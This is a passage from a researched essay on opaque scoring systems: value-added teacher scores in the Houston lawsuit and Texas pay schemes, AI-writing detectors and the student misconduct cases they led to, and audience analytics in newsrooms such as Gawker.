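The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014, and nine teachers joined the case. They asked for an order to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts, but not for damages. The district asked the court to reject all their claims without a trial. On 4 May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith threw out three claims and let one go forward.

The surviving claim concerned procedural due process. Under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, a public employer cannot take away a job protected by contract without giving the employee a fair chance to object. A teacher facing dismissal must get the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them.

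HISD gave teachers a general description of EVAAS and a list of the pupils assigned to them. It could not give them SAS's equations or computer code, and the court found no support for its claim that teachers had all the test results they would need. HISD neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert witness had also failed to reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

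Texas already gave teachers a hearing before dismissal, where they could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. A teacher could ask her principal what was wrong with a lesson he had watched, but the hearing was little use against a score of −2.01, because no witness from the district could explain how SAS had arrived at it.

An error might stay uncorrected even if a teacher could prove it. Suppose the list for the class of 25 wrongly includes a colleague's pupil, who finished 30 points below prediction. Without her, the other 24 average just under 2 points below prediction. The index rises from −1.5 to about −0.9, and the rating changes from "Below" to "No detectable difference". But the pupil's result now counts against the colleague, whose own rating may drop.

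HISD told teachers that it could not recalculate one score without paying to rerun the whole district's analysis, which could change every other teacher's report. Judge Smith was troubled that the district put cost ahead of accuracy, but he was more concerned about what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". If each score depends on all the others, a teacher needs the data behind all of them to be sure that hers is right.

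Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because an independent laboratory can retest a preserved urine sample, but nobody could independently verify an EVAAS score.

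HISD also argued that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith let SAS keep its secrets but held that a public employer could not use them as an excuse to violate its employees' rights. If secrecy conflicted with those rights, the employer would have to give up its policy. The Amsterdam court answered a similar argument from Uber by requiring it to give drivers information. HISD's other argument was that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith found it very hard to believe that an officer would feel free to ignore the score when the district's own board used it to identify ineffective teachers.

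The three other claims failed because the law asks much less of a government on those points:

- The teachers argued that it was irrational to judge them by EVAAS. Smith replied that governments may use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.
- They argued that the system was too vague to show them how to avoid dismissal. Smith held that they knew a low score could cost them their jobs and had a general account of how the system worked.
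- They argued that aligning classroom ratings with the scores denied them equal protection. Smith did not see how that practice sorted teachers into classes at all.

The court objected that teachers could not check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. It did not find that EVAAS measured teaching badly, but a score can be calculated correctly and still be a poor measure of teaching.

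### Who could give reasons

HISD's board approved the policy and accepted the recommendations to dismiss teachers. Under Davies's test, people are accountable for what they can change, and the board could have kept any teacher it wanted, so it was accountable. But it could not give a proper reason for the dismissals. An employer that relies on a principal's opinion can ask the principal to explain it, and one that relies on its own spreadsheet can recalculate the figures. HISD could do neither with the scores it took from SAS, and SAS had not decided that anyone should lose a job.

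The district could have kept EVAAS and still avoided much of this. For example, it could have used a low score as a reason to observe a teacher's lessons, and based any dismissal on what the observers saw. The teacher could then have disputed their account.

The parties settled in 2017, before trial. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union, HISD agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel of staff and district representatives to discuss appraisals.

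The settlement left HISD free to use the scores for other purposes, and for dismissals if a supplier disclosed its calculations. Capo said that no contractor was willing or able to do so. HISD had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

### Useful on average, unreliable for one teacher

The best-known evidence for value-added scores comes from the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, who found that teachers' scores predict how their pupils do years later, including whether they go to college and what they earn. That is hard to explain if high-scoring teachers merely drill their classes for one test. So a district that ignores the scores may be leaving some children with teachers who do them lasting harm. Ravitch notes that Friedman testified for HISD in the Houston case.

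The American Statistical Association accepted in its 2014 statement that the scores are correlated with pupils' later outcomes, but it mainly questioned how much a score can show about one teacher. The standard errors are large even with several years of data, so rankings are unstable. In the few studies where schools assigned teachers to classes at random, the correlation between a teacher's earlier score and the next class's gains was generally below 0.5.

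The association also reported that differences between teachers explain only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores. This does not mean that teachers have little effect on children, because the figure reflects only how teachers differ from one another.

The finding and the cautions are compatible. The class of the teacher in the earlier example finished 3 points short, with a standard error of 2 points. If the true differences between teachers also have a spread of about 2 points, the best estimate is that half of her shortfall is luck and that she is really 1.5 points below average. Of 100 teachers with her result, about 14 would actually be average or better.

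If a district replaced all 100 with average teachers, their pupils would gain about 1.5 points on average. An economist studying the policy would correctly report that it worked. But the district would have dismissed 14 teachers who were at least as good as their replacements, and it could not have identified them from their scores. At an index of −2, the cutoff for Houston's goal, about 8 in every 100 dismissed teachers would still be at least as good as their replacements.

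A Tennessee court did not address this problem in a case that Smith cited. It reasoned that if a plaintiff can win a civil case with 51 percent certainty, a state can surely rely on a score with 68 percent confidence. But the two percentages measure different things. The 68 percent is how often a score would fall within one standard error of the true value if chance were the only source of error. It is not the probability that a teacher with a low score teaches badly, which also depends on how many teachers teach badly.

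More data would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not correct a model that consistently scores certain pupils' teachers too low. The association mentions gifted pupils and those with disabilities. A gifted child who already gets nearly every question right has little room to improve, however good the teaching. Education Week (2017) also lists teachers of English-language learners among those at risk of low scores in Houston.

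The association also warned that the studies supporting the scores came from districts where little depended on them. If Campbell's law holds, the scores will be less informative once districts use them to decide who keeps a job. A year later, the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) likewise cautioned against using the models for high-stakes decisions.

Supporters of the scores can reply that principals make mistakes too, and that a weak teacher who stays will have a new class every year. Both points are true, but they are better reasons to look closely at a teacher with a low score than to dismiss her on the score alone.

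### Test growth in Texas in 2025 and 2026

In the week of the Houston ruling, Texas settled a separate lawsuit and agreed to remove a rule that required districts to use four specific growth measures under the state's recommended appraisal system. Value-added data was one of the four, according to Mitchell (2017), in *ATPE settles lawsuit over state's teacher evaluation system*. But every district must still appraise each teacher on the progress of that teacher's own pupils, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Agreement Affirms Key Components of Teacher Evaluations in Texas*.

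The state's Teacher Incentive Allotment also funds raises that depend partly on growth. KERA News' *Arlington ISD considers Texas' pay-for-performance teacher program* (2026) gives the requirements. For the "Recognized" level, 55 percent of a teacher's pupils must meet growth standards and the teacher must earn 74 percent of the points in a classroom observation. This level brings $3,000 to $9,000 a year, depending on how poor the school's pupils are. The "Master" level requires 70 and 90 percent and brings $12,000 to $32,000.

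Fort Worth and other districts near Arlington already take part in the Texas teacher pay program or are about to join. Arlington was considering a pilot at 24 schools, but trustee Sarah McMurrough questioned whether teachers fully control the measures. Teachers can also earn a raise without a growth score if they are certified by a national board. Texas kept that option after a review, Edison (2026) reported in *Texas keeps national certification included in teacher pay program*.

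Since 2023 a state-appointed board has run the district, with Mike Miles as superintendent. In August 2023 a county judge temporarily halted an earlier evaluation plan (Community Impact, *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system*, 2023). In March 2025 the board voted 8–0 for a new system covering roughly 11,000 teachers, despite the union's objections to linking it to pay (Houston Landing, *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan*).

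Houston ISD's (2025) guidebook for the 2025–26 school year bases 35 percent of a teacher's rating on pupils' results, 45 percent on classroom observations, 15 percent on planning and professionalism, and 5 percent on the school's overall performance. Growth accounts for 30 of the 35 points for pupils' results for most teachers of reading, mathematics and science in grades 2 to 8. One measure of growth is the share of pupils who make at least 60 percent of a year's expected growth by the middle of the year.

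This is much simpler than EVAAS, and a teacher with her pupils' results and growth targets could work out that share herself. But the district awards points by percentile, ranking her share against those of other teachers in the same group. It then ranks teachers' total ratings and sets in advance the percentage who will be at each level. Three percent are "Unsatisfactory" and another 37 percent fall below "Proficient I". Those percentages would stay the same even if every teacher in Houston improved.

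The district uses a fixed distribution because tests differ in difficulty. This stops a kindergarten teacher from earning points more easily than an algebra teacher, and it prevents principals from rating everyone highly. These are real problems, but ranking solves them by assuming that each group has the same share of weak teachers.

From 2026–27, the rankings set returning teachers' pay on a scale from $70,000 to $101,000. Houston ISD's *HISD's New Pay-for-Performance Model, Explained* lists some safeguards, including a two-year average after the first year and temporary pay protection for teachers whose ratings fall. Averaging two years will reduce the effect of luck.

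To check her rank, a teacher still needs the results of everyone else in her group, and correcting one colleague's results could move her across a boundary. Smith identified a similar problem in 2017, but his ruling protected jobs, and the Tennessee court held that teachers had no comparable right to a bonus. A Houston teacher who believes a mistaken rank has cut her pay may therefore have a weaker claim than one who has been dismissed.

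## Universities: students accused by AI-writing detectors

Universities that suspect a chatbot wrote a student's essay often use a detector. The best known comes from Turnitin, an American company that already sold plagiarism checks to universities when it added AI detection in April 2023. As in Houston, the institution buys a score that its own staff cannot recalculate.

### How a detector reaches a percentage

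A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. After "The results of the experiment were", a model will often continue with "significant", while a student might write "puzzling". Many detectors look for this predictability.

One common measure is **perplexity**. The detector runs an essay through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the *N* words have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). If every word has a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5, and if every word has a probability of 1/20, it is 20. A low value suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people who write careful, conventional prose also get low values.

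Some detectors apply such statistics directly or compare the probabilities that different language models assign. Others are classifiers, programs that learn from many texts labelled as written by humans or machines. Turnitin uses classifiers trained to detect differences in word probability. According to its guidance for customers, its model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Turnitin counts sentences above a set threshold as AI-written and reports the percentage of sentences in that group.

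If an essay has 80 sentences of ordinary prose and the model puts 40 of them above the threshold, the report shows 50 percent. That figure is the share of prose sentences flagged, not the chance that the student cheated. The flagged sentences may not make up half the document, because the model skips lists, headings, references and tables.

A score of 100 percent means that every sentence the model evaluated passed the threshold, perhaps narrowly, not that the essay is certain to be machine-written. The 80 sentences share an author and a style, so they are not 80 independent pieces of evidence. If the model mistakes the style for a machine's, it may be wrong about all of them. Turnitin requires at least 300 words of prose and warns that results for essays of a few hundred words will be mostly "all or nothing".

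The percentage can also depend on when the work was submitted. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a page of release notes, lists updates in October 2025 and February 2026 that left existing reports unchanged. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before the October update might score differently from the final version submitted after it.

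A plagiarism checker shows the grader the book or website that a passage matches, and the student can dispute the match. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI-writing detector cannot cite a matching source, so nobody can check its output against one. The detector's report highlights sentences in blue, but this only shows which sentences the model flagged.

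### What Turnitin says its tool is for

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* tells instructors that the model may misidentify human writing and should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student". The company says it supplies data and leaves educators to decide whether misconduct occurred. Since July 2024 it has hidden scores from 1 to 19 percent because it found more false positives in that range. Students see the report only if an instructor or the university shares it.

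Turnitin sounded more confident when it launched the tool, writing in a 2023 post, *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". A few months later, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said that "behind each false positive instance is a real student" and asked educators to use the score to start a conversation, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023).

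The University of Melbourne has made this advice a rule. Under its staff guidance, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, a high score alone is not grounds for an allegation. Staff must first find other evidence, such as invented references, odd file metadata, or language very different from the student's earlier work.

An invented reference is better evidence than a change in a student's language. A marker can look up the reference, and the student can try to explain it. A change in language is more ambiguous because it can also come from working with a good tutor.

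### How often detectors are wrong

To measure false positives, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote, and the easiest to find are those from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Turnitin says it tests every new model on more than 700,000 such papers and keeps false positives below 1 percent. The University of Melbourne describes an earlier test in which Turnitin found a false positive rate of 0.7 percent on 800,000 papers. In a separate set of about 7,000 documents, Turnitin's detector caught 84.2 percent of those with AI writing.

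Those are the vendor's own figures. Independent researchers have also found low false-positive rates for two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on application essays from before ChatGPT, and both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But the detectors also have a "mixed" label. When the researchers counted mixed essays as AI use and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold. A university that investigates "mixed" essays may therefore get a much higher error rate than the vendor advertises.

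*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the same two detectors on 200 human-written texts, including news articles and Reddit posts, and 200 machine-written texts. Both detectors classified every text correctly. This is good evidence that the tools can work well, but a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing would still make no errors on 200 human-written texts about 13 percent of the time.

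Detectors are harder to test on recent writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran abstracts of academic papers from 2023 to 2025 through both detectors. Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Some researchers may have used AI to write their abstracts, so nobody can say how many of these flags were mistakes. For the same reason, a marker can't tell whether a flag on a new essay is a mistake.

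Publicly available detectors vary far more. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. At their standard settings, Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts and Log-rank flagged every one, which makes Log-rank useless at that setting.

After native speakers edited the texts without changing their content, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25.2 to 31.6 percent, while the share flagged by MAGE fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. So at least some detectors respond to polish as well as to authorship. One of the three researchers works for the editing company, and the study did not include Turnitin.

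### Second-language writers

The worry about second-language writers goes back to a 2023 experiment, which its author describes in the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors of the time wrongly labeled as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had especially low perplexity, which suggests that a limited vocabulary made the writing predictable.

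That result shows how early detectors performed and is weak evidence about the ones universities use now. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of medical education, pools six experiments and reports median false-positive rates of 55.7 percent for non-native writers and 3.2 percent for native writers. If those experiments used tools from 2023, these medians are also weak evidence about current detectors.

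Newer findings are mixed. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that in Czech, non-native speakers' essays were on average less predictable than native speakers', the reverse of the earlier pattern. Turnitin has reported that its tool treats the two groups differently only in texts below its 300-word minimum, but it is the vendor, and at least one marker at Melbourne disagrees. The tutor told the student magazine Farrago, in *The Algorithm on Trial*, that students who had learned to build English sentences by formula "tend to get flagged".

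There is less evidence about autistic students, who are at the centre of one of the court cases. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes as anecdotal the evidence that detectors and human readers mistake these students' style for a machine's.

### What a one percent error rate means for a university

Suppose a university runs 50,000 essays a year through a detector that catches 85 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These rates are close to the ones Turnitin published. If AI systems wrote 10 percent of the essays, the detector catches 4,250 of those 5,000 and also flags 450 of the 45,000 that students wrote themselves. Innocent students wrote 9.6 percent of the 4,700 flagged essays.

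If AI systems wrote only 2 percent of the essays, the detector would flag 850 machine-written essays and 490 human ones, so 37 percent of the flagged students would be innocent. That share is higher because the detector flags far fewer machine-written essays, while the number of innocent students flagged hardly changes.

Actual AI use may be well above 10 percent. Turnitin reported that 53.6 percent of Australian university submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026). If half of the 50,000 essays were AI-written, only about 1 percent of the flagged essays would be false positives.

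But InDaily's article also notes that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed. If a course allows students to use AI for grammar or structure, the detector can correctly flag the work of a student who broke no rule. The misconduct officer then has to find out what the course allowed and what the student did, because the score doesn't show either.

If each essay carries a 1 percent risk of a false flag, an honest student who writes 20 during a degree has an 18 percent chance of being flagged at least once. This assumes the errors are independent, which they probably are not. A detector that wrongly flags one essay because of a student's style may well flag that student's other essays too. Fewer honest students would then be flagged than the 18 percent figure implies, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A misconduct officer could easily take the second flag as confirmation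 of the first.

The *Advisory* from Mount Royal University in Canada argues that a score cannot prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, which requires guilt to be more likely than innocence. One of its reasons is that Turnitin disclaims this use. But the disclaimer does not change how likely it is that a flagged essay was machine-written. In the example with 10 percent AI use, about 90 percent of flagged essays are machine-written, which is well over half.

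There are better reasons for Mount Royal's conclusion. The university does not know its base rate, and the rate for one kind of student may differ from the average. The 450 innocent students also cannot use anything in the report to show that they are the exceptions, so they have to prove their innocence some other way.

### Australian Catholic University: proving one's own authorship

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them concerning AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). These cases were referrals, and many of the students may have broken the rules.

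ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. She would not say how many students ACU had wrongly accused.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 5,400 of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. AI accounted for half of the confirmed breaches, so even if ACU confirmed all 600 of the other cases, it would have confirmed only about 600 AI breaches. Those 1,200 breaches and the 1,500 dismissals add up to 2,700 cases, which leaves 3,300 unaccounted for. Either the internal figures are too high, as Broadley says, or thousands of referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach.

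Several accused students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers emailed students asking for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories. Broadley said the university no longer does this. Such records may help an honest student who happened to keep them, but a student who planned her essay in her head and typed over her only draft has nothing to send.

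A paramedic student sent in dozens of pages. The evidence against him was a report that highlighted 84 percent of his essay. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Bergin's documents indicate that ACU regularly relied on the report alone. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case in which the Turnitin report was the only evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the student's account, unless officers started cases on the report alone and dismissed them only when someone reviewed the file.

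An accusation can also be dismissed too late to prevent harm. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, received an accusation by email while on a hospital placement and applying for graduate jobs. ACU took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her missing out on a graduate position. Nobody can confirm how the hospitals interpreted the transcript, but an employer comparing applicants had an obvious reason to prefer a complete one.

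ACU stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show that the university had known about problems for more than a year. Broadley acknowledged delays and said the university regretted the effect on some students. Accusations continued after the change. In September 2025 a student complained online that someone at the university thought AI had invented a heart rate in an assignment, and asked how else one could write a heart rate.

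### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby started at Adelphi University, on Long Island in New York, in August 2024. He is autistic and joined Bridges, a paid support program for students with conditions like autism. In November he handed in a history essay that he had worked on with a Bridges tutor. Turnitin rated the essay 100 percent AI-generated. His professor, who knew he was in the program, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI.

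The professor had reasons besides the detector result. He wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby "or any college student", Newsday reports. Adelphi later told the court that he had relied on ten years' experience and had graded thousands of papers. He and Newby disagree about whether Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written.

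According to Nassau County Supreme Court's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the university's academic integrity officer notified Newby on 3 December that the professor "has found you responsible" and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and that the system now seemed to him to treat a student as responsible by default unless the student objected again. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed.

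Newby asked for an appeal. The officer refused two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence and reasoning sufficient. The officer thus attributed the finding to the professor, who thought making it was the officer's job.

Newby sued, and on 28 January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, but they can overturn a decision that has no rational basis or departs from the university's own rules. Marber found both faults:

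- The professor's email undermined the accusation, and the university's decisions rested on that accusation.
- Adelphi's code promised an adviser of the student's choice, and Newby did not get one.
- The integrity officer had not considered the two detector results in Newby's favour.
- The same officer issued the decision and ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Marber did not decide who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI, but the decision contains no such finding. The two results in Newby's favour are not strong evidence, because nobody can check them or Turnitin's. But Adelphi's code required it to weigh the relevant information, and it had accepted one detector's result while ignoring two others.

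A workshop is a mild penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. His mother told Newsday that the family had no choice but to sue and had spent six figures on legal costs. Newby had also asked the court to make Adelphi reimburse tuition, fees and related costs. Marber did not grant this, and denied every request she had not specifically addressed. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so other judges in the state do not have to follow her ruling. Students can still use it to argue their case when a university has broken its own rules, but few families could pay as much as Newby's did to sue.

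### The Michigan suit: suspicion without a detector

In February 2026, a University of Michigan student with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders sued the university over three accusations that she used AI in a Great Books course. She says in her complaint that the accusations depended heavily on "subjective judgments" about her writing style. The instructor allegedly wrote that one paper made him "immediately suspicious". He had also posted publicly that grading had made him "paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere", according to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*.

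Software did play a part. CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school* reports that the complaint mentions "AI comparison" outputs that someone generated from the student's own outlines and content. The complaint calls these self-confirming, which is a good objection. If a chatbot writes an essay from a student's outline, it will make her points in her order, so some resemblance to her own essay doesn't prove that she used AI.

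The student's clinicians had warned that her conditions could make her writing formal in tone and very regular in structure, and that readers might mistake it for a machine's. The university put her on disciplinary probation and required a 1,000-word reflective essay. It also paused her appeal while a federal office considered her civil rights complaint, which the office soon dismissed. She says the sanctions and a missing grade are keeping her from graduating.

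These are one side's allegations. In July the judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, in a decision excerpted by Reason, so she must attach her name to the accusation to pursue the case. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that she could proceed with her disability discrimination claims (Dorsey, 2026). The ruling lets her try to prove those claims but does not establish that she wrote the papers unaided.

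Michigan could ban every detector and still face this dispute, because people, like detectors, can mistake a tidy style for a machine's. This also weakens the usual safeguard of asking a marker to confirm the detector's result, since the two may agree only because they made the same mistake. Suppose markers pick out 1,000 suspicious essays, half of them AI-written, and run them through the detector from the earlier example. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the human essays, only 5 of the 430 flagged students are innocent. But the markers chose these essays because they read like a machine's, so the detector may well be wrong about the human ones more often. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of them, 50 of the 475 flagged students are innocent.

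### What markers are up against

Teachers have good reason to suspect AI use. In a survey of American college professors that Newsday cites, 73 percent had dealt with integrity problems involving students and AI. If a university does nothing, students who do their own work compete for grades with those who do not, and some graduate without having learned to write or to analyse a source.

Markers' own judgment is a poor alternative to detection software. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, University of Reading researchers slipped ChatGPT's exam answers in among students' answers. The markers almost never flagged them and gave them grades as good as or better than the students'. The guide also describes detectors as quite effective on text taken straight from a chatbot. A university that drops its detector may therefore accuse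 fewer innocent students but also miss most of the cheating.

Markers also have little time to investigate. The Melbourne tutor said that they are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while properly investigating who wrote one takes about two hours. A tutor with 200 essays is paid for 100 hours. If one essay in ten looks suspicious, investigating those 20 would take another 40 hours. A detector gives a percentage within minutes, which makes it tempting to use instead, and the tutor believed the university had brought it in to save money.

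Drafts, editing histories and a conversation about the essay can provide better evidence. A student who can explain why she chose one source over another probably at least understands the essay. But live questioning is hard on anxious students, a point made in the Michigan complaint. It can also be perfunctory. One Melbourne student waited four months for an allegation based on inconsistent referencing and a detector reading above 50 percent. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the only question was whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the case a week later.

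Some universities are moving to supervised writing and oral exams, where proof of authorship matters less because someone watches the student work. The Melbourne tutor was reluctant to give up the essay, which teaches students to build an argument over weeks in a way that a supervised exam cannot easily replace.

### Passing the decision along

Turnitin can say that it never accuses anyone, because it publishes an error rate, warns against relying on the score alone and tells instructors to use their judgment. UW-Superior's *Canvas*, guidance that the University of Wisconsin–Superior passes on to its staff, explains that because some false positives will occur, instructors have to weigh the score against what they know of the student and the assignment. The warning is sensible, but following it depends on the instructor having time to investigate and being able to find other evidence.

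A marker with half an hour can reasonably refer the essay and expect the misconduct office to investigate. Because the office did not teach the course, it may reasonably rely on the marker's view of how the student writes. At ACU, students said they met staff who knew little about their degrees. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, complained that teachers were still held responsible: "The buck stops with the person out the front of the class". The university told students that high volumes of referrals and too few staff had caused the delays.

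Each of them can call their own step provisional because they expect someone else to check it. If nobody does, the student faces a finding that no one has fully investigated. This happened to Newby when the professor and the integrity officer each thought the other was responsible for judging the case.

The university is in the best position to prevent this, because it licenses the detector, sets the marking hours and writes the misconduct rules. It can name one person who must examine the evidence afresh and another who hears appeals. This would cost little, and much less than paying markers for two hours on every suspicious essay. At Melbourne, the tutor said, markers had been pressed to send fewer cases because of the months-long backlog.

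## Newsrooms: audience figures in place of news judgment

News editors decide which stories lead the home page, which ideas reporters pursue and, when money is short, which desks to keep. They once relied mainly on their own sense of what mattered, but most can now also consult software that counts what readers do with each story, often second by second. A newspaper can usually trust this count, whereas a university cannot check a detector's reading. If the software reports 80,000 page views, browsers loaded the page about 80,000 times. Disputes in newsrooms are about whether page views are the right thing to count and who gets to decide.

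### What the dashboards count

A **page view** is a single load of an article. **Unique visitors** are the people who visited a site at least once in a given period, however many pages they opened. Most American news sites earn more from advertising when these figures rise (Stanford University, 2018).

Chartbeat, an analytics company, built one of the first dashboards for journalists rather than advertising staff. The dashboard's best-known feature is a dial showing how many people are on the site at that moment. It also shows the average time readers spend engaged with an article and the share who go on to a second page.

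Subscriptions are harder to credit to an article. Many papers let non-subscribers read a few articles a month and then block the next one with an offer to subscribe. The simplest method credits the sale to the blocked article. If a reader has opened three stories about the school board and then subscribes when the paper blocks a football report, this method credits the football report.

Editors tend to use the live count to decide where to place stories, because they can move a story within minutes. They can use past traffic or subscriptions to decide what to commission. A publisher that totals the figures by writer or desk can also use them to set pay or choose whom to dismiss.

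Software can also recommend where to place stories. In 2013 a digital editor at The Sun, a British tabloid, said that after the election of a new pope, one such program had recommended moving him far down the home page, below the singer Katy Perry. The editor said he had to overrule it. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) reports that Chartbeat's staff often retold the story as a warning. They left recommendations out of their own dashboard to avoid alienating editors.

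Putting a story at the top of the home page also brings it more readers. An editor who had followed the program's advice would therefore have seen Perry's numbers rise and the Pope's fall, which would have seemed to confirm the advice.

### Two stories in opposite order

Suppose a city newspaper publishes two stories on the same morning. One is a set of photographs from a film star's wedding, which took half a day to put together. The other reveals that the city has been overcharging households for water, and took a reporter ten days.

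| Measure | Wedding | Water bills | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 80,000 | 6,000 | Wedding |
| Average reading time | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | Water bills |
| Total reading time | 444 hours | 300 hours | Wedding |
| Subscriptions gained | 8 | 30 | Water bills |
| Subscriptions per day of work | 16 | 3 | Wedding |

All five rows are accurate, so an editor can cite the figure that supports the coverage they want, such as page views for more wedding pictures or subscriptions for more investigations.

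Even when the results are converted to money, the ranking of the two stories depends on how much the paper values a new subscriber. If advertisers pay $10 per thousand page views, the wedding story earns $800 and the water story $60. Adding $60 for each new subscriber brings the totals to $1,280 for the wedding and $1,860 for the water story. At $20 per subscriber, they are $960 and $660. The order changes at about $34, and the value the publisher chooses depends on how long it expects a new subscriber to stay. None of these totals includes the refunds that households might get, whether or not they read the paper.

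Real readers behave somewhat like this. *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) studied 605 million article visits to the website of an unnamed daily newspaper in a large American city. The newspaper allowed non-subscribers two to four free articles in 30 or 60 days and never showed how many were left, so among people who visited equally often, chance largely determined which article was blocked. The economists compared how often readers subscribed when an article was blocked and when it was not, and used the difference to estimate what readers would pay for each kind of story.

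Readers would pay about twice as much for the average article by a local news writer as for one by an entertainment writer. The economists modelled how the paper would assign its staff under different goals. It would move journalists into entertainment to maximise traffic, but out of entertainment and into local news and business to maximise subscription revenue. The model covers only one newspaper, but its results suggest that an instruction to follow the audience could mean either hiring or dismissing entertainment writers.

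### Inside Gawker and The New York Times

Caitlin Petre, a sociologist, studied Chartbeat and two of its customers. She observed Chartbeat's office between August 2013 and January 2014 and held 22 interviews with 16 employees. At Gawker Media, a network of blogs, she did 30 interviews and spent five days between February and July 2014 following the staff chats of two sites. At The New York Times, she held 23 interviews with 20 people between 2011 and 2015 but could not observe the newsroom. Chartbeat reviewed 29 quotations and field notes before publication, removing two and trimming three.

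Chartbeat promoted engaged time as a measure that rewards serious journalism, but its employees admitted that customers were mostly hooked on the dial showing the number of visitors. The dial stopped at the maximum a customer had paid for. One customer with a limit of 2,000 liked this because whenever the dial reached the limit, her team could imagine that the true figure was 5,150.

Gawker displayed its top stories on a screen in the office and publicly ranked its writers by the visitors they attracted. Each site earned a bonus if it beat a monthly growth target. The company also calculated how much salary it paid each writer per 1,000 unique visitors, and writers who stayed above $20 for long risked dismissal. To stay within that limit, a writer earning $5,000 a month had to attract 250,000 visitors a month. One site head mentioned long, carefully written pieces that drew only 10,000 visitors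 in a day. At $20 per 1,000, those visitors would cover $200 of salary, which is less than a day's pay for the writer earning $5,000 a month, though such a piece may have taken a week.

Writers responded by repeating subjects that had done well and by posting as often as they could. One compared posts to lottery tickets, since nobody could predict which would become popular, and said that posting more left less time for reported features. Gawker also wanted writers to talk with readers, so it told them to join the comments on at least 80 percent of their posts. Some said they could meet the target by typing "great point!", an example of Goodhart's law.

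Gawker then offered a bonus for good discussion but had no formula for awarding it, and staff questioned whether the bonus was fair. They were used to a number they could check, and a manager's judgment now looked arbitrary to them.

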